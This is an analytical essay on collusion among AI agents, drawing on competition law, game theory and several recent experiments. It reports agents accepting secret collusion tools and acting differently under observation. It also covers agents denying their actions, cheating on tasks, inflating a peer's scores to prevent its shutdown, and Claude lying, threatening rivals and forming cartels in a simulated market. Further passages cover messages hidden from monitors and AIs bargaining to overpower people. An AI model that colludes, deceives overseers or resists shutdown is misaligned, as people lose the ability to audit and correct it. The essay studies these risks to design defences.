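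This doctrine is probably the most useful for agents. "You take that half, I take this one" is acceptable when two agents have a legitimate search to carry out and need to avoid duplicating work. Rival sellers' agents who send the same message have no such joint task to justify it. An operator can check what the joint task is, whether the agents need the restriction, and whether the restriction ends when the task does.

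### Exemptions for joint research

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act (15 U.S.C. §§ 4301–4306) dates from 1984 and was meant to let rival firms share the cost of research without fearing an antitrust lawsuit. It requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's effects rather than condemn it outright. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a successful private plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act does not protect exchanges of price or cost information beyond what the venture reasonably requires.

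The EU gives a more complete exemption under stricter conditions. Commission Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts joint research agreements if, among other things, all partners get access to the final results. Competing partners may together hold at most 25% of the relevant market when they sign. Partners lose the exemption if they restrict one another's independent research in unrelated fields or, with some exceptions, fix prices or limit output.

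American and European competition rules both give firms more freedom to cooperate if they stay within a stated purpose, and the American rules also reward firms for telling the authorities about their cooperation. An operator could similarly let research agents share code and results freely within a registered project but require separate permission to share credentials or recruit agents from other projects. The European market-share limit has no obvious equivalent inside one company, although a limit on the number of agents or the amount of computing power might serve the same purpose.

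### The hard cases under competition law

Silent price matching is usually legal under both US and EU competition law. In Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount (1954), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour is not in itself an illegal agreement. Since Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), US plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement for their case to proceed. The European Court of Justice ruled in the Wood Pulp case (1993) that parallel prices prove illegal coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. Anthropic's sellers, which matched prices through a public board, would probably break neither law on those facts alone.

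Sellers face more legal risk if they coordinate through a shared service. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) cites the US Justice Department's allegation that RealPage's pricing software let landlords share sensitive data and align their rents. In Eturas (2016), a Lithuanian booking platform had told travel agencies in a message that it was capping their discounts. The European Court of Justice said that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in collusion, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. By that standard, the whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm did enough, but an agent that reads a plan to collude on a message board and says nothing does not.

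Courts have judged boycotts largely by what the boycotters want. In Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court upheld an order against them even though they said they were fighting piracy. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until their fees rose. But in NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), it protected a boycott by Black residents of a Mississippi county who wanted equal treatment. DeepMind's protesters had mixed aims. They wanted honest proofs, but reopening the problems would also have given them another chance to win credit. An operator could follow the courts by letting agents refuse to take part in wrongdoing but forbidding them to withhold work to get more access or computing time.

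Competition law is of little help with the solo test, because all the agents belong to one company. In Copperweld v. Independence Tube (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under section 1, and EU courts also treat a company group as a single unit. The three agents in the language contest may also have served colleagues at one firm. In such cases authorisation matters most, and the closer human comparison is an employee who exceeds their authority.

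### What carries over to agents

The legal test of intent is hard to apply to AI agents. American prosecutors have to prove intent to convict someone of a criminal antitrust offence, as the Supreme Court held in United States v. United States Gypsum (1978). Yet Idowu and colleagues note that an agent might learn to collude without any internal state corresponding to knowing it. The firm using the agent may not intend collusion either. Jain and Kiran had two agents running on Google's Gemini decide how much of two products their firms should make, without telling them to coordinate. When the instructions stressed efficiency, each agent had taken over one product after two rounds. When the instructions told the agents to dominate and undercut their rival, the agents took five rounds to specialise partly.

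Jain and Kiran call the firms' specialisation anti-competitive market division, but firms can also specialise because it is cheaper, and the article describes only one ten-round run of each version. If it was market division, a rule based on bad intentions would miss it, because the firms divided the market faster under the more innocent instructions. Judging an arrangement by its type or effects avoids this problem, and courts in civil cases often do so already.

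The legal approach is also weaker for AI agents because they lack a stable identity. A court can ban a director from running companies, but a developer can replace a banned model. In Idowu and colleagues' example, "Model A" becomes a "Model A.1" that differs by 1%. The firm behind the agent, its principal, lasts longer, so holding the principal responsible would preserve most of the legal approach, provided that investigators can find out which principal an agent served.

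The slow pace of competition law may be the biggest difference. The European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016 for a cartel that had started in 1997. DeepMind's cheats finished in under half an hour. If harm can happen this fast, a lot of it can occur while operators wait for a full study of effects, so they have more reason than courts to forbid some types of conduct outright. But operators can often investigate agents more thoroughly than a court can investigate people, for example by experimenting on a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did.

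The same control over software weakens an old argument for tolerating silent price matching, which is that a court can hardly order a shopkeeper to forget a rival's price. A firm can withhold that price from an agent or choose an agent that does not retaliate. Bichler and colleagues found that withholding prices is an unreliable remedy, but regulators could still demand changes to an agent that would be absurd to demand of a person.

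### Measuring collusion with Colosseum

*Colosseum*, a framework first released in February 2026, turns part of this question into a measurement for teams that share one goal. Agents exchange messages and then make choices, such as which software task to take. If F_n is an outcome's score under the designer's goal and F_c its score under a coalition's hidden one, the framework treats each member of the coalition as if it were maximising

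(1 − λ)F_n + λF_c.

A loyal agent has λ = 0, and one that cares only about the hidden goal has λ = 1. An auditor can't observe λ directly and has to infer it from behaviour. If an agent's instructions imply λ = 0 but its behaviour implies λ > 0, the framework calls this "unprompted collusion".

The auditor compares F_n, which measures the common goal, with and without the coalition. If the coalition lowers F_n by at least Δ, it is "Δ-collusive". To see who gained, the auditor calculates each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have got by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it got. In this invented example, A and B form a coalition and persuade C and D not to take better tasks.

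| Agent | Reward | Best available reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus its own, or 5 − 1 = 4. If the same team would have earned 28 without the coalition, the loss to the common goal is 28 − 22 = 6.

An auditor needs both numbers. In a simulated hospital, some coalitions included the agent that distributed supplies to the departments. When these coalitions were told to favour themselves, they usually gained an advantage, while the hospital as a whole did about as well as it did with loyal agents. An auditor who looked only at the common goal would have missed them. But the advantage can also fail to reveal a coalition, because regret is calculated with everyone else's choices held fixed. If A and B claim the best tasks, and a penalty deters C and D from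 claiming the same ones, then C and D may have no better option left and so no regret.

The main experiment, run on 19 models, gave two agents in a team a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. A language model also read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. In a second version, the two agents were told to maximise their joint reward.

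| Change compared with a public channel only | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |

The gains in 11 of the 19 models are weak evidence that a private channel leads agents to collude. If the channel made no difference, each model would be about as likely to show a gain as a loss, and 11 or more would show a gain about a third of the time. The framework's own tests also found no reliable increase in advantage across models. GPT-4.1-mini did show a significant increase over 50 repetitions, but the researchers had picked it because it scored high in the first round.

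The messages changed more reliably, but the average collusion score rose by only 0.51, on a scale where 1 means very weak hints and 2 means mild coordination that "could be normal cooperation". In one message presented as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a job that suits it and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", which would be good advice in any team. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel.

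People also find these judgements difficult. When three people rated 36 conversations, their agreement was fairly high on whether collusion had occurred (0.76, where 1 is perfect) but lower on whether agents had tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others (0.51). The language model agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person did.

In one experiment, a monitor read the private messages of agents instructed to favour each other and publicly reported suspicious ones, which cut the agents' average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it affected anyone else. This is close to the secrecy criterion, and it would also catch two honest agents avoiding duplicate work. Another experiment tested a measure that did not require anyone to decide which conversations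 were collusive. Every agent received a reliable record of a colleague's availability, and acceptance of false claims about it fell from 8 cases in 40 to none.

Colosseum's tasks are simpler than most real ones. Agents make their choices once, their rewards have exact formulas, and the auditor knows in advance who belongs to the coalition. The language contest would be hard to audit this way because the three users had incompatible goals, so there is no common F_n. Price matching has a similar problem, since sellers and customers want different prices. An auditor could use their combined welfare, but would then have to do the same economic analysis as a competition authority.

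Even a single goal can produce the wrong answer if the designer states it badly. If F_n counts accepted proofs, DeepMind's cheating agents raised the score from 37 to 71, and the agents that boycotted the task look like the harmful coalition. If F_n counts correct answers on the solo test, agents raise the score by helping one another. To detect that violation, the designer would have to include in F_n how accurately the test measures each agent alone, which means deciding beforehand that help is forbidden.

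## Measures that target only harmful coordination

After deciding which coordination to forbid, an operator still has to stop it without stopping the rest. Selective measures either punish harmful agreements or give honest ones support that harmful ones don't get. Both require someone to tell harmful agreements from honest ones, and some mistakes will affect agents doing useful work.

### Official channels with a monitor

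An operator can let agents talk to each other and monitor their messages. Idowu and colleagues recommend designing the whole system for monitoring, with records of every message, every action, and everything agents read from or write to shared memory. Overseer agents with no stake in the task would search these records for suspicious patterns. Operators would also audit some runs at random, because agents that can predict an inspection might behave well only during it. An audit could replay a run with one communication channel closed, to check whether the agents still act together.

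These measures work only if harmful exchanges pass through the channel in a form the overseer recognises. Language models can hide messages in ordinary text, and Idowu and colleagues think there are too many possible codes to search them all. Agents might also use a private channel if someone offered them one.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether LLM agents would collude voluntarily. In four-player games, they offered one agent either a secret line to a partner of its choice or secret hints for the pair. They described the tool as unfair to the other players, and the agent could decline it without penalty. The tool took effect only if the chosen partner also agreed.

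Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. In one game, players put cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. Partners with a secret channel told each other their cards and promised not to challenge each other, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to about 32.

Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same secret line neutrally, without calling it unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every time and Qwen accepted 58% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted every neutral offer of a line when the prompt did not mention an evaluator. They responded differently when told that an evaluator could inspect the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol still accepted every neutral offer, but its acceptance of hints labelled unfair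 fell from 68% to 36%. Claude Opus 5's acceptance of neutral hints fell from 100% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every neutral offer, but it did the same when told that the evaluator could not inspect the decision, so mentioning an evaluator seems to have been enough to make it refuse.

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer to every offer. This is hard to defend for the neutral offers, because a private line becomes collusion only when agents use it against somebody. The standard offer also presented the tool as coming from the game's designer, so an agent could reasonably think it had permission. Without that detail, two models accepted the secret line much less often, while the others changed little.

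A model that refused only harmful offers would itself be a selective measure. Qwen2.5-72B came close under the standard wording, refusing every tool labelled unfair and accepting every tool open to all players equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well, so its caution would also have blocked useful help. Its refusals did protect the other players, but this depended on GPT-4.1 choosing it as a partner. GPT-4.1 picked Claude in 97% of the hint offers it accepted, and because Claude always declined, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

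### How large a fine has to be

An operator that finds collusion in its records can punish the agents. Idowu and colleagues suggest lowering their reward or score, removing tools or memory, restricting them to low-value dealings, or excluding them temporarily or permanently. All of these can serve as fines if they take away something the agent seeks.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how large a fine has to be. With a 0.9 chance of another round, cooperating at 3 a round is worth 30 in total, and cheating is worth 14. Suppose that the agreement is collusive, and that in each round the operator detects it with probability q and fines each agent F. Continuing is then worth

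(3 − qF) / (1 − 0.9) = 30 − 10qF.

Once qF exceeds 1.6, this falls below 14. Each agent then does better by cheating its partner, and the collusion ends.

The operator will sometimes mistake honest cooperation for collusion. If it does so with probability f in each round, the honest agreement survives as long as fF stays below 1.6. A fine therefore ends the collusion and spares the honest agreement if

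1.6/q < F < 1.6/f.

With q = 0.2 and f = 0.02, any fine between 8 and 80 does this.

| Fine | Value of continuing to collude | Value of continuing to cooperate honestly | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 29 | both |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | honest cooperation |
| 50 | −70 | 20 | honest cooperation |
| 100 | −170 | 10 | neither |

If f equals q, the monitor flags a truce as often as a cartel, so any fine, however large, imposes the same expected penalty on both.

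Within the range, smaller fines are better, because fining honest agents by mistake lowers the value of their agreement even when it survives. A fine of 10 lowers that value from 30 to 28, while a fine of 50 lowers it to 20. Once a fine has ended all the collusion, every agent the operator still punishes is innocent, so an operator that looked only at those cases might abolish a fine that is still preventing collusion.

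The operator can use random audits to check less often if it also raises the fine. If it checks only one round in ten, q falls to 0.02 and f to 0.002, and the range for the fine becomes 80 to 800. This works only if agents have that much to lose.

The calculation assumes that agents care about fines. Many volunteers in the attack on Hugging Face thought they had already failed their task, so a lower score would hardly have deterred them. The calculation also assumes that an agent isn't fined in the round when it cheats its partner. If the operator fines it in that round too, the collusion ends only when qF exceeds 16/9, or about 1.8.

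Idowu and colleagues cite work by Chica and colleagues in which simulated sellers that learned to set prices by trial and error reliably came to collude. As the penalty for charging more than the market average increased, collusion fell close to zero. But an honest seller with higher costs might also charge more than average, so this kind of rule could have a high f.

### Whom to fine

A monitor may detect that a group of agents colluded without identifying which ones took part. Similar training can also make agents act alike without any agreement between them. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing collusion to particular agents the attribution problem, and warn that penalties may be arbitrary until it is solved.

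Suppose two agents in a group of ten collude, and the operator can't tell which two, so it fines all ten whenever it detects collusion. While the collusion lasts, the eight innocent agents pay fines as often as the two colluders, so f rises to q for the eight. A fine large enough to stop the colluders is then also large enough to break up honest agreements among the others, unless the colluders give up at a smaller fine. Group fines may still be useful if the eight know who is responsible and can tell the operator.

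Punishment is harder to target when agents are copies of the same model. An operator can reduce one copy's score, but the others may go on doing the same thing. Retraining the model would affect all of them, including those that behaved well. Idowu and colleagues add that it is extraordinarily difficult to work out which training episodes or parts of a network produced a collusive result.

Agents can also escape punishment by changing their identity. An agent that can abandon its account and open another for c will never pay a fine larger than c. In the example with q = 0.2, fines can end the collusion only if a new account costs more than 8. A platform can require a deposit of that size from every newcomer and take fines out of it. However, deposits also discourage honest newcomers, and Idowu and colleagues recommend admitting new agents often because outsiders can disrupt an established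 cartel.

### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of penalties on language models. Two agents each ran a firm and decided how much of two products to make, without writing to each other. The more the firms made of a product, the lower its price. The experiment repeats one by Lin and colleagues, in which firms colluded by dividing the market, each mostly leaving one product to the other.

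The figures from Lin's experiment show why firms are tempted to divide a market. Each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity made of it. In one version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. If the firms compete, each should make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Each product then sells for 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and chooses the most profitable amount, it makes 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800 a round.

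Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of their market. The first had no governance. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, two programs enforced rules. One, which used no language model, checked each round's quantities and market shares. The other could issue a warning, then fines, then a suspension. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Firms could earn back their good standing.

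The researchers give a condition under which such penalties should work,

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a penalty, S its size, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. In the prisoner's dilemma Δπ is 3 − 1 = 2, so the condition asks for an expected fine of 2, slightly more than the 1.6 calculated above. Between 1.6 and 2, colluding still pays better than competing, but each agent would gain even more by cheating its partner. With Lin's figures, a fully divided market brings each firm about 356 extra, or 20% of its profit. A fine of 35% would then have to hit in at least 56% of rounds, and a fine of 100% in at least 20%.

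The table shows the results of 90 runs of each version. The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4 and measures how much more concentrated and specialised the firms' production was than under competition.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the highest score | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

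The rules reduced the average score for all six combinations of models, including pairs of different models. The program had to issue at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and it imposed 427 fines in all. The written ban had no reliable effect, and with GPT-5 Mini the score even rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Words can have more effect in other settings. When Zeng and Rudzicz added ethical concerns to their offer of a secret tool, the larger models accepted at most 16% of the time. Turning down a single offer that comes with a warning may be easier than giving up profit round after round.

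The comparison doesn't show that the fines alone caused the improvement. Under the enforced rules, each firm also received a notice every round describing what the program monitored, the firm's own status, and how to recover it, while the written ban never changed. Notices without fines might have produced part of the improvement. The experiment also had no group of firms known to be competing honestly, so it didn't measure how often the program would fine innocent firms.

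It is also uncertain whether customers benefited. The program penalised concentration and specialisation, and the researchers then used the same two measures to judge its success, so firms could have improved their scores by learning what triggered a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean high prices. Lin's firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, for a total of 85 units of each product. The resulting price was 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3, but this outcome would still receive the highest score on the index.

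### Rewards for informers

Agents inside a secret agreement have more information about it than a monitor does. Competition authorities use this kind of inside knowledge through leniency programs, which spare the first cartel member that confesses from a fine. The truck maker MAN, for instance, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the truck cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering agents the same deal, with smaller rewards for late or incomplete reports, so that each agent has a reason to report first.

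Suppose an agent can cheat its partner and report the collusion in the same round, in return for a reward W and freedom from fines. This is worth 14 + W, compared with 30 − 10qF for continuing. Reporting therefore pays if

W > 16 − 10qF.

Without fines, the reward would have to exceed 16. If q is 0.1 and F is 10, the fines are too small to end the collusion by themselves, but they lower that threshold to 6. The reward also needs an upper limit, because agents might collude on purpose and take turns reporting each other. If the reported agent pays the fine of 10, the pair loses money on each staged report as long as the reward is below 10.

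Agents may also invent collusion to collect the reward or harm a rival. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that informers in groups of robots pay a deposit, which they lose if their report proves false. The deposit can be small if the checker is accurate. Suppose the reward is 8 and one false report in ten succeeds. A deposit of 1 then makes lying unprofitable, since 0.1 × 8 is less than 0.9 × 1. If the checker is right only half the time, the deposit has to exceed 8, and truthful informers would then lose money on average too.

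Colluders might punish an informer later, so the proposal hides who informed by publicly penalising the informer along with the rest. Colluders might also defeat a report by quitting the scheme before anyone checks the report. In that case, the informer receives the deposits that the quitters had paid to guarantee their loyalty. This second safeguard only works against a conspiracy organised enough to hold deposits, so it doesn't work against sellers that silently match prices.

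Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed for silent collusion, which needs no confession. The platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price if the others then punish it with cuts of their own. Each seller therefore wants to cut first, so prices fall to the competitive level, and in theory the platform never has to pay. In practice, the platform would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, because a rival may cut its price just to win back customers. Tran and Yu's experiment on a copied market might make it possible to tell the two apart.

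Evidence on whether agents confess is mixed. Cahyono let an auditor question agents that had learned to accept each other's unverified work. They had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without seeing the log. When questioned, they truthfully told the auditor that the log had not arrived, and none covered for its partner. They may have seen nothing to hide, in which case they would answer honestly when asked but have no reason to come forward.

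Zeng and Rudzicz asked four newer models that had accepted the secret line whether they had done so. None of them denied it when the observer could check the record. When the observer could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it and Claude Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.6 Sol denied it in 13% of these cases, or 40% if admitting it might lose points. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting a fair tool, so its denials do not necessarily show a wish to hide wrongdoing. An operator should still investigate a confession using its own records and give little weight to a denial.

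### Rules about what agents may exchange

An operator can also forbid the kinds of message that help colluders more than anyone else. In 2016 the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to. The announcements let rivals signal their plans to each other but were of little use to customers, who could not rely on them. A platform for agents could similarly allow sellers to post prices at which they will actually sell but block statements about future prices. Idowu and colleagues also suggest telling agents about their rivals' behaviour only after a delay or as an average, which would make it harder for a cartel to notice when a member cheats.

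Rules of this kind can easily become too strict. A Harvard Business Review article, which Infobae published in Spanish, describes a simulation in which AI agents looked for deals for firms. The researchers varied how much commercial information the firms disclosed, how much the agents could decide alone, whether they could see one another's reputation, and how rigid a protocol they had to follow. A rigid protocol reduced progress in the early and middle stages of a deal. Reputation helped agents attract attention and judge one another, and autonomy helped later, when they had to commit.

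The article gives no figures for these effects and doesn't specify what the protocol required, so a better protocol might have done less harm. Some of the deals that the protocol stopped may also have been bad. But the result shows that a rule can prevent useful agreements even when it leaves agents free to talk.

Disclosure was the only one of the four changes that helped consistently, which complicates any attempt to hide information from cartels. The shipping case suggests deciding what to hide based on what buyers need. A buyer's agent needs to know what a seller offers and at what price, but rarely needs the seller's unconfirmed plans.

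### Contracts and mediators

A platform can help agents keep good agreements instead of punishing bad ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this: repeated dealings, reputation, mediators and contracts.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a contract could state that an agent that cheats a cooperating partner must pay that partner 2.5. Like a deposit of that size, this payment makes cheating a cooperator less profitable than cooperating. It also raises the payoff for cooperating with a cheater from 0 to 2.5, which is more than the 1 from cheating back. Each agent should therefore cooperate whatever the other does, even in a single round.

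A mediator is a program that makes decisions for agents that delegate to it. Two agents know in advance that if both delegate, it will cooperate for both, and if only one does, it will defect on that agent's behalf. An agent loses nothing by delegating, because a partner that doesn't delegate cannot exploit it.

Tewolde and colleagues had six models play one another in four games of this type. When a contract or mediator was available, each agent proposed one, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal. On the scale in the table, 0 is the result if everyone cheats and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

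| Support for cooperation | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated dealings | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: the partner's own past dealings | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation: also those of its past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without support, every model except the old GPT-4o almost always cheated. Reputation worked surprisingly badly, especially when the models had more information. Models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record. This is bad news for platforms that hope to restrain agents with trust scores, but Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that other versions of reputation might work better. For example, the agents in this experiment had no agreed way to interpret a record.

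Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, because contracts can move payments between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous. A firm whose agent negotiates badly may prefer a mediator that cooperates for both sides.

None of these mechanisms by itself supports only useful cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, contracts and mediators can make that outcome stable. Repeated dealings and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if further rounds are likely enough. The proof applies to a truce, but also to a cartel between two sellers who both prefer high prices to competition. The researchers warn of this risk, and Tewolde lists as an open question whether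 such mechanisms can support useful cooperation without also helping agents collude. Their games did not include possible losses to anyone outside the group, and no one represented outsiders in the vote.

A platform can use contracts selectively by refusing to enforce harmful ones. This selective enforcement could also repair some of the damage from blanket measures. For example, cutting the chance of another round from 0.9 to 0.4 ends both a cartel of sellers and a truce with the same payoffs. The agents in the truce could then continue under an approved contract, because the platform would refuse to enforce only the sellers' contract.

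This approach depends heavily on the reviewer recognizing harmful contracts. Sellers could submit a contract that fines any seller working outside its assigned region, and describe it as a way to avoid duplicate effort. They could also appoint a mediator that sets the same high price for all of them, much as the US Justice Department accuses RealPage's software of doing for landlords. If the reviewer approves either arrangement, the platform will enforce the cartel itself, which is worse than failing to fine it. Wrongly rejecting an honest contract does less damage than wrongly fining honest agents, because the agents can revise and resubmit the contract.

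## How much to restrict: the arguments weighed

Blanket measures stop useful agreements along with harmful ones, while selective measures let some harmful agreements through. An operator choosing between them, or deciding whether to restrict agents at all, has to compare the harm each measure would prevent with the useful cooperation it would block.

### A rule for comparing harm and cost

Let p be the chance that agents coordinate harmfully if the operator does nothing, and H the harm they would then do. Let p′ and H′ be the same quantities with the measure in place. B is the value of the useful cooperation lost, including any conflicts that agents can no longer avoid. The measure is worth having if

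pH − p′H′ > B.

In an invented example, a company plans a research project with a swarm of agents. Without restrictions, the chance of harmful coordination (p) is 1% and the damage it would do (H) is $1 billion, so the expected harm is $10 million. Cutting the agents off from one another would lower the chance to 0.4% but lose useful work worth $4 million. If harmful coordination would still do the same damage, the expected harm would fall to $4 million. The restriction would then be worth having, because the $6 million reduction in expected harm exceeds the value of the lost work.

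But agents that coordinate despite the measure probably use a back-channel, where the company will take longer to notice them. If hidden coordination does twice the harm, the expected harm with the measure is 0.004 × 2,000 = 8. The measure then reduces expected harm by 2, which is less than its cost. It breaks even when the remaining coordination does 1.5 times the original harm.

A measure can also pass this rule and still be the wrong choice, because another measure may have a larger net gain. Suppose a monitored forum would lower the chance to 0.6%, leave the harm at 1,000 and cost only 1. It would reduce expected harm by 4, for a net gain of 3, while isolation gains 2 even on the favourable assumption. Choosing isolation over the forum would reduce expected harm by 2 more but cost 3 more.

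The hardest number to estimate is p. If a company completes n similar projects without an incident, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about 3/n. It would need 300 projects without an incident to rule out a chance of 1%, and 750 to rule out 0.4%. It would need even more if every project used the same model, because their failures would not be independent. An operator can collect this much data on minor misconduct, such as unauthorised messages, but estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened have to rely on arguments about how agents will behave.

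### Restricting until agents can be trusted

The most cautious position is to keep agents apart by default and let them interact only when there is evidence that they can be trusted together. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, which offers guidance for financial firms, already starts from a similar default. It tells firms to list which types of agent may communicate, filter what they exchange and log every message.

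The most far-reaching proposal aimed at coordination itself is to make large swarms illegal. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues for this in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026). He thinks agents need a human who follows what they do, and that a human can do this for perhaps fewer than ten agents. Wright (2026) reports in *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* that other experts also want stricter regulation of swarms. The AI safety researcher David Krueger has gone further by founding a non-profit that wants a moratorium on AI development, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*

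Davenport's cap would block less useful work than one might expect. It would have allowed Anthropic's teams of automated researchers, which had five and nine agents. It would have banned Anthropic's 45-agent search for security flaws and OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Davenport calls OpenAI's result impressive, but notes that the company could not rule out that the agents had seen the data of a human researcher who was close to a solution.

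The number ten is debatable. In the Hugging Face attack, 1,200 agents posted about 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. At that rate, ten agents would post about 580 in a week. One person could read that many, and a small team could keep up with several times as many agents. Reading everything the agents do and think is much harder. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the attack's investigators, semi-jokingly called the investigators' AI-assisted analysis a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

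More seriously, a simple cap would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, so officially every group had one member. An effective cap would have to count all agents that can reach the same systems, whether or not anyone intended them to interact. A company with tens of thousands of agents would then need thousands of separate environments.

Davenport wants a permanent limit. A temporary limit needs some way for agents to earn trust, and agents that always work alone provide no evidence of how they would behave in a group. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and that developers publish very few tests of groups. He adds that showing a model has no hidden long-term goal would not be enough. Many copies of a model use the same code and websites, so something they all read there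 could make them misbehave at the same time. Anyone who favours isolation until agents can be trusted should also favour trials of small groups in sealed environments. Otherwise the restriction and the resulting loss of useful cooperation will last indefinitely.

### Providing channels and teaching cooperation

Google DeepMind researchers would instead give agents channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored", in the words of their paper, quoted in *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (The Indian Express). In the rule's terms, they expect hidden channels to make H′ much larger than H.

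Davenport quotes the same DeepMind paper to support his ban. Its researchers, drawing on Elinor Ostrom, call ease of monitoring "the single most critical factor" in whether shared governance can work. They expect agents to do much of the monitoring, but admit that how to arrange this is unsolved. Davenport thinks only people can do the monitoring. Both proposals therefore treat monitoring as essential, but they differ over whether agents can be trusted to report on one another. The evidence is mixed. A quarter of the agents in DeepMind's swarm objected to cheating, but models in the Berkeley experiments inflated a peer's scores to save it from shutdown.

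Monitoring also becomes less useful if people can't read the messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that agents may drift towards compressed formats simply because these are more efficient. An operator could require a readable explanation with every message, though the explanation might not match the agent's real reasoning. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes trade-offs between security and performance in networks of agents as fundamental. An operator that keeps a channel readable may have to accept slower agents, and that loss belongs in B as well.

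The Cooperative AI Foundation takes a broader view. Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, because different kinds of training cause different problems. Agents trained to work as subagents may defer too easily to other agents. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may exaggerate them or hide their work so that others can't claim it. Agents trained to compete may exploit or threaten one another.

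His example of the last problem is Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. After Anthropic introduced training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both for Opus 4.8. The agents formed cartels even with rivals they treated ruthlessly, so making agents distrust one another may not reduce collusion.

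Anderson wants agents that can cooperate without colluding, resist bad influence without becoming stubborn, and avoid both exploitation and needless fights. He also says researchers are far from knowing how to balance these aims, so his position is more useful for deciding what to study than for deciding whether to close a channel next week.

### Letting AI systems make deals

One can also argue that collusion between AI systems is not always bad for people. Suppose the most powerful AI expects a rival to overtake it soon and doubts that the rival will respect its goals. It then has a reason to attack first, like agent B in the example of the computing cluster, and people might die in the fight. If both AIs mostly want what people want, even an unauthorised bargain between them would be much better than a fight. On this view, people need to prevent collusion only in special circumstances,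 chiefly when they use one AI to check whether another is deceiving them.

This depends on the AIs being well disposed towards people and too evenly matched for either to be sure of winning. If they are hostile, the same ability to bargain would let many copies act against people as if they were a single agent. People could then lose control without the smaller failures that might have warned them. Yudkowsky's two systems make this kind of bargain when they agree to overpower people and then toss a coin.

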